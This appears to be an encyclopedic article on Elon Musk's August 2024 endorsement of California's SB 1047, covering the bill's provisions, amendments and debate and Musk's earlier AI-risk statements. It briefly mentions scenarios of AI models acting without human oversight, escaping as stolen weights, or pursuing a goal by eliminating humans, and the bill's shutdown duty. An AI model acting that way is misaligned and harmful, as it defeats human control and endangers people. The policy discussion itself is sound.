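# Elon Musk's 2024 endorsement of California's AI safety bill SB 1047

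## SB 1047 and who stood where before Musk spoke

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023, wrote on his social network X on 26 August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, counted him among the bill's high-profile supporters and quoted him calling it "a tough call". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Senator Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight of massive corporations in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

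SB 1047's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, but the summer was more contentious. Wiener told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". On 25 August the bill was awaiting a vote by the full Assembly, the legislature's lower house.

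### What the final bill required

The duties fell on whoever trained a "covered model". In the text that the legislature sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model once the extra training reached 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

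No model on the market met the bill's test, so it would have applied to future models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out in July that no publicly released model had used 10^26 operations. ABC News, in *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*, reported in late August that none had cost $100 million to train.

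Its purpose was to prevent "critical harm", which covered:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions, that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- loss on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
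- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm did not count if the model made no material contribution to it, or if it came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide from August 2024, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's help.

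Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by skilled and well-funded attackers. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its own control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. It also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out which tests it would run, how those tests would account for later modification of the model, and under what conditions it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company chose the protocol's contents, and no official had to approve them, but it did have to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full text on request.

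Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

Other duties continued after release. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have to sign an annual statement of compliance. The company would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model acting on its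 own rather than at a user's request, if either demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

The bill's whistleblower protections were unusually broad. A developer could not prevent employees from reporting concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the model fell below the bill's thresholds or nobody had broken a law. Contractors and unpaid advisers had the same protection, and the company had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

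The attorney general would enforce the bill, and could sue for damages and ask a court to order a company to change or stop what it was doing. Developers could be fined for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the $100 million threshold. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety protocol with those of other companies whose models were as powerful, so a company with a markedly weaker protocol ran a legal risk.

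The bill's territorial reach was less clear than either side claimed. Wiener insisted that it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever the company was based, as the state's data privacy law does. A laboratory in Texas would then have had the same duties as one in San Francisco unless it gave up the Californian market. But the bill contained no clause to that effect, and defined a "developer" only as a person or company that trained a covered model. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), known as a16z, had raised this gap with Wiener on 2 August, arguing that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders and that developers could therefore avoid the bill by moving away. Wiener's amendments two weeks later did not close the gap. A company that sold its models to Californians would probably have had trouble persuading a judge that the law did not apply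 to it, but the bill left that question to the courts.

### What the August amendments removed

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with a long set of changes that Wiener had proposed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described them as a response to various parties, including the AI developer Anthropic. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center's lobbying arm, outlined them for the group in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

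The amendments removed a requirement in earlier drafts that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which investors opposed to the bill had emphasized. Companies would instead file an ordinary statement, and the bill created no new crime. The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator, and gave its main jobs (updating the operation counts, issuing safety guidance and writing rules for auditors) to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. They also removed civil penalties for violations that had neither done harm nor created an imminent danger.

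The change of legal standard drew less attention and perhaps mattered more. The earlier draft required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and its only explanation of the phrase was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The amended bill instead required "reasonable care", the precautions that a sensible person would take in the same position. Courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases, and every developer was already subject to it under ordinary tort law.

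Other changes made the bill stricter. With the regulator gone, companies had to publish redacted versions of their safety protocols and audit reports, which they would previously have sent only to the state. The rules for auditors became binding. The first audits were also due before 2028, the date given in an earlier California State Assembly committee analysis.

Few opponents changed their position. In a 19 August letter to the Assembly's speaker, released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress acknowledged the added "flexibility and clarity" but still found substantial problems with the bill's basic construction. In its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on 23 August on behalf of a business coalition, the California Chamber of Commerce urged a no vote, arguing that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair the bill.

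### Supporters

Three organisations sponsored the bill, meaning that they helped bring it forward and campaigned for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth movement Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. They mainly argued that the bill asked for little that was new, because the largest developers had already promised the White House, and then governments meeting in Seoul, that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. SB 1047 would turn those promises into law, so that a company could not drop them when its leadership changed or a competitor pulled ahead. In remarks that Goldman quoted, Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, compared the bill with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which he said a future administration could rescind. Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

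Economic Security California Action supported the bill for a different reason. Its director, Teri Olle, criticized the unchecked power of Big Tech in a statement included in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, which Senator Wiener's office published on 28 August.

The best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. Both had endorsed the bill by July. Hinton called its approach "very sensible" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Their support was some evidence in the bill's favor, but it could not settle whether the bill was well drafted, and other eminent researchers who had read it opposed it.

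### Opponents and the replies to them

Investors in startups opposed the bill earliest and loudest. Y Combinator, which funds and trains young companies, organised an open letter from AI startups in June. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024), the signatories feared the bill would harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify) and competition. Andreessen Horowitz sent the most detailed legal critique, a fourteen-page letter dated 2 August. Part of it objects to provisions that were removed two weeks later, such as those on perjury, the Frontier Model Division and "reasonable assurance". The firm also objected that the shutdown duty covered models a developer no longer controlled, but the final definition is limited to models "controlled by a developer".

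The remaining dispute was whether the bill would cover startups. Andreessen Horowitz argued that $100 million was a low threshold, since several of its own companies had raised far more than that to pay for training. It also argued that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. This last point misreads the bill, because that figure applied only to fine-tuning a model that was itself covered, and none yet was. A company that raises $100 million also does not necessarily spend that much on computing for one model. The argument about growth is stronger, because the operation count would have covered more models every year, and in time only the dollar figure would have kept smaller companies out. Wiener answered that the dollar figure was there for that purpose.

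Andreessen Horowitz also raised constitutional and legal objections that would be hard to meet by amending the bill. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, a state may not burden trade between states out of proportion to the local benefit. The firm thought the bill's benefit was close to nil because using AI to build a bioweapon or attack a power grid is already a crime. Supporters would reply that criminal law punishes the attacker afterwards, while the bill dealt with the precautions taken by the company whose model the attacker used.

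OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security and federal agencies have the expertise. OpenAI (2024) warned of "a patchwork of state laws" and of engineers and founders leaving California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the attorney general's role only to argue that the federal government should handle such things. He also supported the aim of developing frontier models safely.

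The real disagreement was over whether Congress would act. Wiener would have welcomed a strong federal law that overrode his own, and the bill deferred to federal law wherever the two conflicted. But he expected "an uphill fight", according to a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Congress's record supported his doubts. As he had told Representative Zoe Lofgren ten days before OpenAI's letter, it had passed no data privacy law and, apart from its move against TikTok, no major technology legislation in decades.

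Google and Meta had also written to Wiener with their concerns. Meta's main concern, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, was that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, expressed the same fear in a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). If the bill applied to business done in California, a company could not avoid it by moving its offices to Austin, and Wiener noted that people had also predicted that companies would leave over the state's privacy law. If Andreessen Horowitz was right about the missing clause, companies did have an incentive to leave.

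Lofgren also complained that Wiener was focusing on "hypothetical existential risks" at the expense of deepfakes, discrimination and lost jobs. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener answered that the state legislature addresses problems one bill at a time, that some thirty other AI bills were still pending, and that engineered pathogens and attacks on the electric grid were not science fiction. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, was unpersuaded. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. She and other Californian members of Congress had also asked Newsom to veto the bill if the Assembly passed it unchanged, an unusual step for federal politicians.

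Several well-known researchers also opposed the bill: Google Brain founder Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Critics in this camp wanted the law to regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, since a developer cannot foresee every use. The bill's defenders could point out that it covered few harms. It made no one liable for ordinary misuse, and it allowed fines only where a violation had hurt someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent danger.

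These arguments reflected a quarrel between two movements, accelerationism and effective altruism. Accelerationists hold that society should build AI as fast as possible and that safety regulation does more harm than good. Online, they call their cause "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and their opponents "doomers". Effective altruism, or EA, tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members have concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe is among the best ways to do that. EA donors paid for much of the early work on preventing one. One of them, Open Philanthropy, funded the Center for AI Safety, and opponents used the connection to present SB 1047 as the project of a small, wealthy sect. When a list of the bill's EA-linked supporters circulated, including groups funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry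 Tan, wrote, "EA just doing EA things."

The money was real, but it had no bearing on whether an audit requirement or a fine was sensible, and Economic Security California Action had its own reasons for backing the bill. Wiener told Lofgren that "Terminator" scenarios were not the bill's focus, which is a fair description of most of the text. But one of the four kinds of critical harm concerns a model acting with little human oversight, and the list of reportable incidents includes a model behaving in ways that no user asked for. These provisions gave people worried about losing control of AI some of what they wanted.

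Some critics instead suspected that rules like these would entrench the richest developers, who could afford the lawyers. They recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for AI regulation in 2023. By late August 2024 this theory fit the facts poorly, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had all criticized the bill.

### Anthropic's letter

Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, was the only large developer to move towards supporting the bill. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought such legislation premature. In July the company offered to back the bill if Wiener amended it, and he adopted many but not all of its changes. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

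Anthropic (2024) thought the bill's main benefit would be making developers more honest about their safety practices. Several developers already had safety protocols much like those in the bill, but others had none, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. Amodei also liked that a company's liability would depend on the quality of its protocol, because this rewarded effective precautions without dictating what they should be. He expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

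He was concerned that the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm had occurred, and that the Government Operations Agency's binding rules for auditors might bring back the prescriptive regulation that the amendments had removed. The bill also still required cloud companies to identify customers, and it kept reporting deadlines that he thought too short and whistleblower clauses that he thought open to abuse. He blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, because they had "underrated" the need to avoid collateral damage "until very late in the process". He did not ask Newsom to sign the bill in the letter. When Musk posted five days later, no other leading developer had expressed even that much support.

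## Musk's warnings about AI and calls to regulate it, up to mid-2024

In the same post, Musk wrote that he had been an advocate of AI regulation for "over 20 years", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*. That would mean since 2004 or earlier, but the public record supports about ten years. Musk began talking about AI as a danger in the spring of 2014, and his first call for regulation in that record dates from October of the same year.

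### The "20 years" claim

Musk often recalls asking himself, as a student, what would most affect the future of humanity. In an interview recorded in June 2008, he gave three answers: the internet, sustainable energy and space exploration (The Henry Ford, 2009, *Transcript of a Video Oral History Interview with Elon Musk*). He gave the same three in an interview with the online teacher Sal Khan, which VoiceTube transcribed. His June 2012 speech to graduates of the California Institute of Technology, printed in full in Fisk's *Magicians of the 21st Century* (2012), covered energy and life beyond Earth but did not mention AI.

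Later versions of the list include AI. Business Insider's *5 things Elon Musk believed would change the future of humanity* puts AI fourth and the rewriting of human genetics fifth. Musk also named five when Sam Altman interviewed him for Y Combinator's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*. The shorter and longer versions may both be true. He said that only the first three struck him as definitely positive, so he could have usually left out the two he had doubts about. But even the longer list doesn't support the claim, because thinking as a student that AI will matter is different from calling for a law about it.

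A writer at Emerj, an AI research and publishing firm, tried to collect every statement Musk had made about AI risk up to early 2017. The earliest he found was a conversation filmed for *Inc.* magazine in April 2014, in which Musk joked about the *Terminator* films. He searched alone and asked readers to send him anything older, but Musk's known private conversations about AI risk do not go back much further. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his authorised biography of Musk, Isaacson (2023) writes that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told Musk in 2012 to add AI to his list of threats to civilisation. Musk thought about it in silence for almost a minute, which would be an odd reaction if he had already been calling for AI regulation for eight years.

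"Ten years" would have been accurate, and it would still have put him well ahead of most politicians.

### Warnings first, law as an afterthought

Musk responded to Hassabis by investing $5 million in DeepMind so that he could watch what it was doing. He also began arguing about AI with his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Isaacson writes that at Musk's birthday party in 2013, Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed people, and accused Musk of favouring his own species. Musk agreed that he was pro-human. When he learned at the end of that year that Google meant to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise money to stop the deal and told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

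Before Musk had made any public statement about AI, he worried both that machines might displace people and that the wrong person might own the machines. Google completed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 and set up a safety council that included Musk. The council met once, and he thought it was worthless.

In his first public remarks on AI, Musk warned of danger but made no proposals. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the field, and when the hosts asked what anyone could do about the danger, he answered, "I don't know." In August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At a *Vanity Fair* event in October, he illustrated a problem Bostrom describes, in which a powerful system pursues a harmless-sounding goal by terrible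 means. He said that a system told to get rid of spam email might conclude that the best way was to get rid of humans.

Musk first called for AI regulation on 24 October 2014, while answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), said he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, maybe national and international. Emerj's writer, who worked from the video, also reports this as Musk's own opinion, but The Register (2014) printed it as "Increasingly scientists think there should be some regulatory oversight", attributing it to scientists. The remark was tentative in both versions, and newspapers mostly preferred his next one, in which he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

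Musk funded research on AI safety before he pushed for regulation. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young charity concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Galef (2015) announced the gift on FLI's behalf in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. Leading AI researchers had just signed an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, and in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) Musk said he agreed with them. Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015), which Musk advised.

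Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received a share of $7 million by July. Open Philanthropy, which later funded the Center for AI Safety, contributed to the programme. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a joint grant of £1 million to the Cambridge centre and Bostrom's institute at Oxford for policy and technical research. These grants were not lobbying, though FLI supported SB 1047 nine years later.

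Musk was careful at this stage to add that he did not oppose AI. At the Boao Forum in China in March 2015 he compared it to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and hard to contain, and said that people should put "vastly more effort" into safety than into advancing the technology. In May he went beyond research priorities and asked President Obama, in a one-to-one meeting, to regulate AI. "Obama got it," he told Isaacson, but he realised that the president would not act. By the end of the year Musk had helped to found OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google.

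### What he asked the governors for

Musk made his fullest case for regulating AI on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of American state governors. e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview* transcribes his remarks on AI. He argued that regulation normally comes late. A lot of bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years the government sets up an agency. He said society had survived that delay with cars, aircraft, drugs and food because those products harmed only some people. AI threatened civilisation as a whole, he said, so regulation should not wait for a disaster.

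Musk also argued that competition keeps any company from stopping on its own. In his view, a company that suspects its rivals are building AI has to build it too, and if it slows down for safety, its shareholders will ask why. He wanted regulators to tell "all the teams in the game" to pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to continue.

Taken literally, that is a system of prior approval, much stricter than SB 1047, which did not require official approval before a company trained or released a model. Musk may not have meant it literally. He also told the governors that he was "against over regulation for sure". Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, said he was surprised to hear a call for rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with", according to Connecticut Public (2017). Ducey also asked what the rules would be, beyond "slow down". Musk gave a milder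 answer, that government should first set up an agency to understand the situation, according to a sceptical commentary from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

This became his standard position. Three weeks later, he told Tesla's investors on a call that the government should have at least "insight" into anything dangerous to the public, which he distinguished from "oversight". He said officials should find out what was going on and then decide which rules were appropriate, and he denied wanting to stop AI development. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted this as an attempt by Musk to soften his message after Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg and several roboticists had criticised the speech.

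CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* confirmed that direct car sales also came up that weekend in Musk's private meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut. Many states forbid carmakers to sell directly to customers, which is how Tesla sells its cars. Wanting fewer rules about car dealers and more about AI is consistent, but it shows that Musk treated regulation case by case. It also shows that he knew the difference between a law that cost him money and one that did not yet apply to anything he sold as an AI company.

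In March 2018, at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Texas, Musk again called for a public body with "insight and then oversight", as SXSW quoted him. He added that he did not normally advocate regulation, according to the International Business Times, and that nobody would let private individuals build nuclear warheads, which he considered less dangerous than AI. A month later, in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, he warned that a superintelligent AI could become an "immortal dictator". *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reported this as another alarm, and the warning came with no proposal.

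In September 2018 Musk said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that "This was futile", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. He had talked to Obama, members of Congress and the governors. He thought they had not understood, did not believe the danger was close, or did not know what to do. He recalled that the car industry had fought off compulsory seat belts for more than a decade despite unequivocal evidence, and said there would be no time for such a delay with AI. He still favoured a government committee that would learn about AI before proposing rules. But he had become "fatalistic", and had turned some of his hopes to Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, reasoning that people might merge with AI if they could not control it.

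### His own regulators

Musk often cited existing safety agencies as models for AI regulation. He asked the governors whether the public would want to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter. In another conversation with Rogan, reported in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Elon Musk Talks Auto Safety and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, he said he wanted an AI regulator like the FAA or the Food and Drug Administration.

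Musk clashed with the agencies that regulated his own companies. In September 2018, the month of the first Rogan interview, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued him over a tweet claiming he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He settled, paying $20 million and giving up the chairmanship, but told a television interviewer that December, "I do not respect the SEC." He later spent years trying to get out of the settlement's terms. In January 2021, after a dispute over a SpaceX test flight, he wrote that the FAA's space division had a "fundamentally broken regulatory structure", though he said its aircraft division was fine.

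The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was the closest precedent for AI regulation because it oversaw Musk's software for steering cars. In February 2023 Tesla recalled more than 360,000 vehicles after the agency found that their driver-assistance system could behave unsafely at junctions. Tesla fixed the fault with a software update, and Musk complained that calling this a "recall" was outdated and wrong.

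This makes Musk's general praise for safety agencies a poor guide to how he would behave towards one that supervised his own AI company. It doesn't prove that he was insincere about AI. A manufacturer can believe in aviation safety rules and still think that a particular official has applied them badly, and Musk had openly told the governors that being regulated could be "pretty irksome".

### Effective altruism

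Some critics of SB 1047 saw it as an effective-altruist project, and Musk had some links to that movement too. In August 2015 he spoke alongside Bostrom on a panel about AI at the movement's main conference. In August 2022 he recommended *What We Owe the Future*, in which William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argues that protecting the people of the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. Musk called the book "a close match for my philosophy".

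Musk's thinking did match MacAskill's, but he seems to have reached it independently. In his 2012 speech at Caltech, he told students that civilisation would probably be all right, but that even a 1 percent chance of disaster was worth a fair amount of effort to guard against, by which he meant settling Mars. Many effective altruists reason about AI the same way. They also compare charities by measured results and often give away a fixed share of their income, practices that Musk's praise for MacAskill's book does not mention.

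### The pause letter and xAI

On 22 March 2023 FLI published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Musk signed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others.

Most coverage of the letter was about the pause, but the signatories also wanted governments to use the time to create new AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, set up an auditing system, and establish liability for harm caused by AI. These proposals were far more detailed than any Musk had made himself, and they overlap with a good deal of SB 1047, which would have required cloud companies to identify their largest customers and developers to hire auditors. Of everything Musk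 had signed before August 2024, the letter is the best evidence that his endorsement followed from his earlier views.

It is awkward evidence, because he was starting an AI company at the same time. He had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, two weeks before the letter appeared. In April, Isaacson writes, he gave its engineers three goals: a bot that could write computer code, a politically neutral chatbot to compete with OpenAI's, and eventually a general intelligence that would reason and pursue truth. He announced the company on 12 July, ten weeks before the six months he had asked for would have ended, with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*).

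Musk did not break the letter's terms, because the pause applied only to systems stronger than GPT-4, and Grok, the chatbot that xAI released that November, was weaker in the company's own tests. But he admitted to Isaacson that he was starting "way behind" OpenAI in chatbots, and a pause on the most advanced systems most helps those trying to catch up.

Musk said he founded a company because he could not make AI safe from the outside. "I can't just sit around and do nothing," he told Isaacson that spring. On Twitter in July, he said that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not look realistic. He thought xAI's models would be safer if they cared about understanding the universe, because such an AI would probably want to preserve humanity as an interesting part of it. He offered no test of this hope. He also feared that Google's and Microsoft's chatbots would absorb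 what he called the "woke-mind virus", a concern that falls outside the usual meaning of AI safety and that SB 1047 did not address.

People who shared Musk's fears objected to this explanation. When reports of the new company first circulated, the Center for AI Safety warned in its newsletter that it would increase competition between developers and leave less time for safety. Musk had made the same argument to the governors six years before. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center, then became xAI's safety adviser for $1 a year and no shares. He told Time that the warning still stood, and that when he raised competitive pressure at their first meeting, Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race." Hendrycks hoped that governments would deal with the problem. On this account, Musk's company was consistent with his calls for regulation, since he would race because others were racing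 and ask the state to slow everyone down.

### Referees and probabilities

On 13 September 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, brought Musk and other technology executives to a closed meeting where each had three minutes to speak before a group discussion. During the discussion, Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt raised existential risk, attendees told Fortune (2023), while IBM's chief executive opposed other companies' proposals to license AI developers. Musk told reporters afterwards that the industry needed a referee, as a sport does.

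He used the same comparison in November at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government held the first international summit on AI safety. He described a "third-party referee" who could watch what the leading companies were doing and sound the alarm, and he repeated that insight had to come before oversight. This position, almost unchanged from 2017, was less demanding of companies than the pause letter or the later SB 1047, because the referee could only raise an alarm, not fine companies or take them to court.

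Musk was slower to put a number on the danger. In May 2023 he called the chance that AI would annihilate humanity small but not zero. In March 2024, at a conference in California, he said that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance was about 10 or 20 percent, and that good outcomes were still more likely than bad ones. He gave no calculation, and the figure is best read as a measure of how worried he was. Anyone who believed it had reason to accept substantial regulation, though Musk was by then spending heavily to build larger models.

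By June 2024, people close to Musk were already promoting the California bill. Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, noted that Hendrycks was one of its main backers and that FLI, which had received millions from Musk, also supported it. Musk himself did not endorse it until almost twelve weeks later.

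## What Musk said on 26 August 2024 and what the bill would have meant for xAI

Musk posted on Monday, 26 August, at about 4 p.m. California time. OpenAI had come out against the bill the previous Wednesday, and the Assembly had until Saturday, 31 August, to approve it, as Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) noted. The Assembly passed the bill on Wednesday, 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text a day later. Fortune's report on the Assembly vote (2024) put Musk's post on Tuesday, but the post itself is dated 26 August.

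Musk's two sentences about the bill came amid other late appeals for and against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had just urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him, according to Hetzner. On the day of the Assembly vote, Bengio published an article supporting the bill in *Fortune*, as Senator Wiener's office noted.

### The wording

Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quotes both sentences in full. Musk began by calling the decision "a tough call" that would "make some people upset". He did not name them, but he probably meant the investors and founders who had campaigned against the bill all summer.

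Musk's difficulty with the decision is a little surprising. Five months earlier he had put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and someone who believes that should readily accept an annual audit. He may have doubted that this bill would reduce the danger, or disliked giving California more power over companies. His phrase "all things considered" suggests that he had weighed the arguments on each side, but he never published them.

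Musk said California "should probably pass" the bill, which was waiting for a vote in the Assembly that Monday. He did not mention Newsom, whose signature it would also need.

In the second sentence he wrote that he had long wanted AI regulated like "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public". That fairly summarizes what he had been telling audiences about aircraft and drugs since 2017, but it only loosely describes SB 1047. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug before anyone can sell it. SB 1047 required no such approval and let each company write its own safety protocol. American car regulation is a closer match, since carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in when something goes wrong, but the government still writes the safety standards for cars.

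By writing "product/technology", Musk also skipped over one of the main objections to the bill. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". A person can want strict rules for a medical device that uses AI and still oppose rules for the general-purpose model inside it. Musk treated the two as the same without giving a reason.

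### The follow-up posts

In later remarks reported in Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024), Musk called the bill a "bitter pill" and repeated that he was only being consistent. He also wrote, "The xAI team is primarily in Palo Alto, so this affects us too."

This last remark is the most informative thing he wrote about the bill that day, because it is the only one that concerns his own interests. The reason he gave is open to question, because the bill did not settle whether a developer's location mattered. If Wiener was right about the bill's reach, xAI would have had duties because it did business with Californians, wherever its engineers worked. If Andreessen Horowitz was right that a developer could avoid the bill by moving away, location did matter, but the bill did not settle whether the engineers or the computers counted, and xAI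 had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee.

Musk did not name any of the bill's provisions in these posts or respond to objections, including OpenAI's argument five days earlier that Congress should handle the matter. As far as the public record shows, he did not write to Newsom or any legislator, testify, or send anyone to lobby. His representatives did not immediately reply to Business Insider's request for comment.

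### Did xAI take a position?

There is little evidence that xAI supported SB 1047, though some accounts say it did. California legislative committees list the organisations that register a position on a bill. The privacy committee's analysis for 18 June lists 39 supporters, 19 opponents and four groups that wanted amendments. Neither xAI nor Musk is among them.

Their absence from the lists means little, because the lists predate the post by ten weeks and also omit OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. In June the industry was speaking through trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, which both opposed the bill. All four companies sent their own letters later that summer, but no letter from xAI is known.

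Dan Hendrycks was an informal link between xAI and the bill. He advised xAI on safety, and the lobbying arm of his Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill. Critics had already accused him of a conflict of interest over shares he held in an AI company, and he gave away about $20 million worth in response, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. But his lobbying for his own organisation did not commit xAI to supporting the bill.

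Musk endorsed the bill personally, but xAI is not known to have endorsed it as a company. The nearest thing to a company position is Musk's use of the word "us" in his follow-up, though he ran xAI and it probably would not have contradicted him.

### Which Grok models the bill would have covered

When Musk wrote that the bill "affects us too", it would not yet have covered any model xAI had built. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used 3.0 × 10^25 operations to train Grok-2, which it had released that month. That is less than a third of the 10^26 needed for a covered model. The bill also had a threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, but it did not apply to Grok-2. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for the Grok models with those for the nearest OpenAI models.

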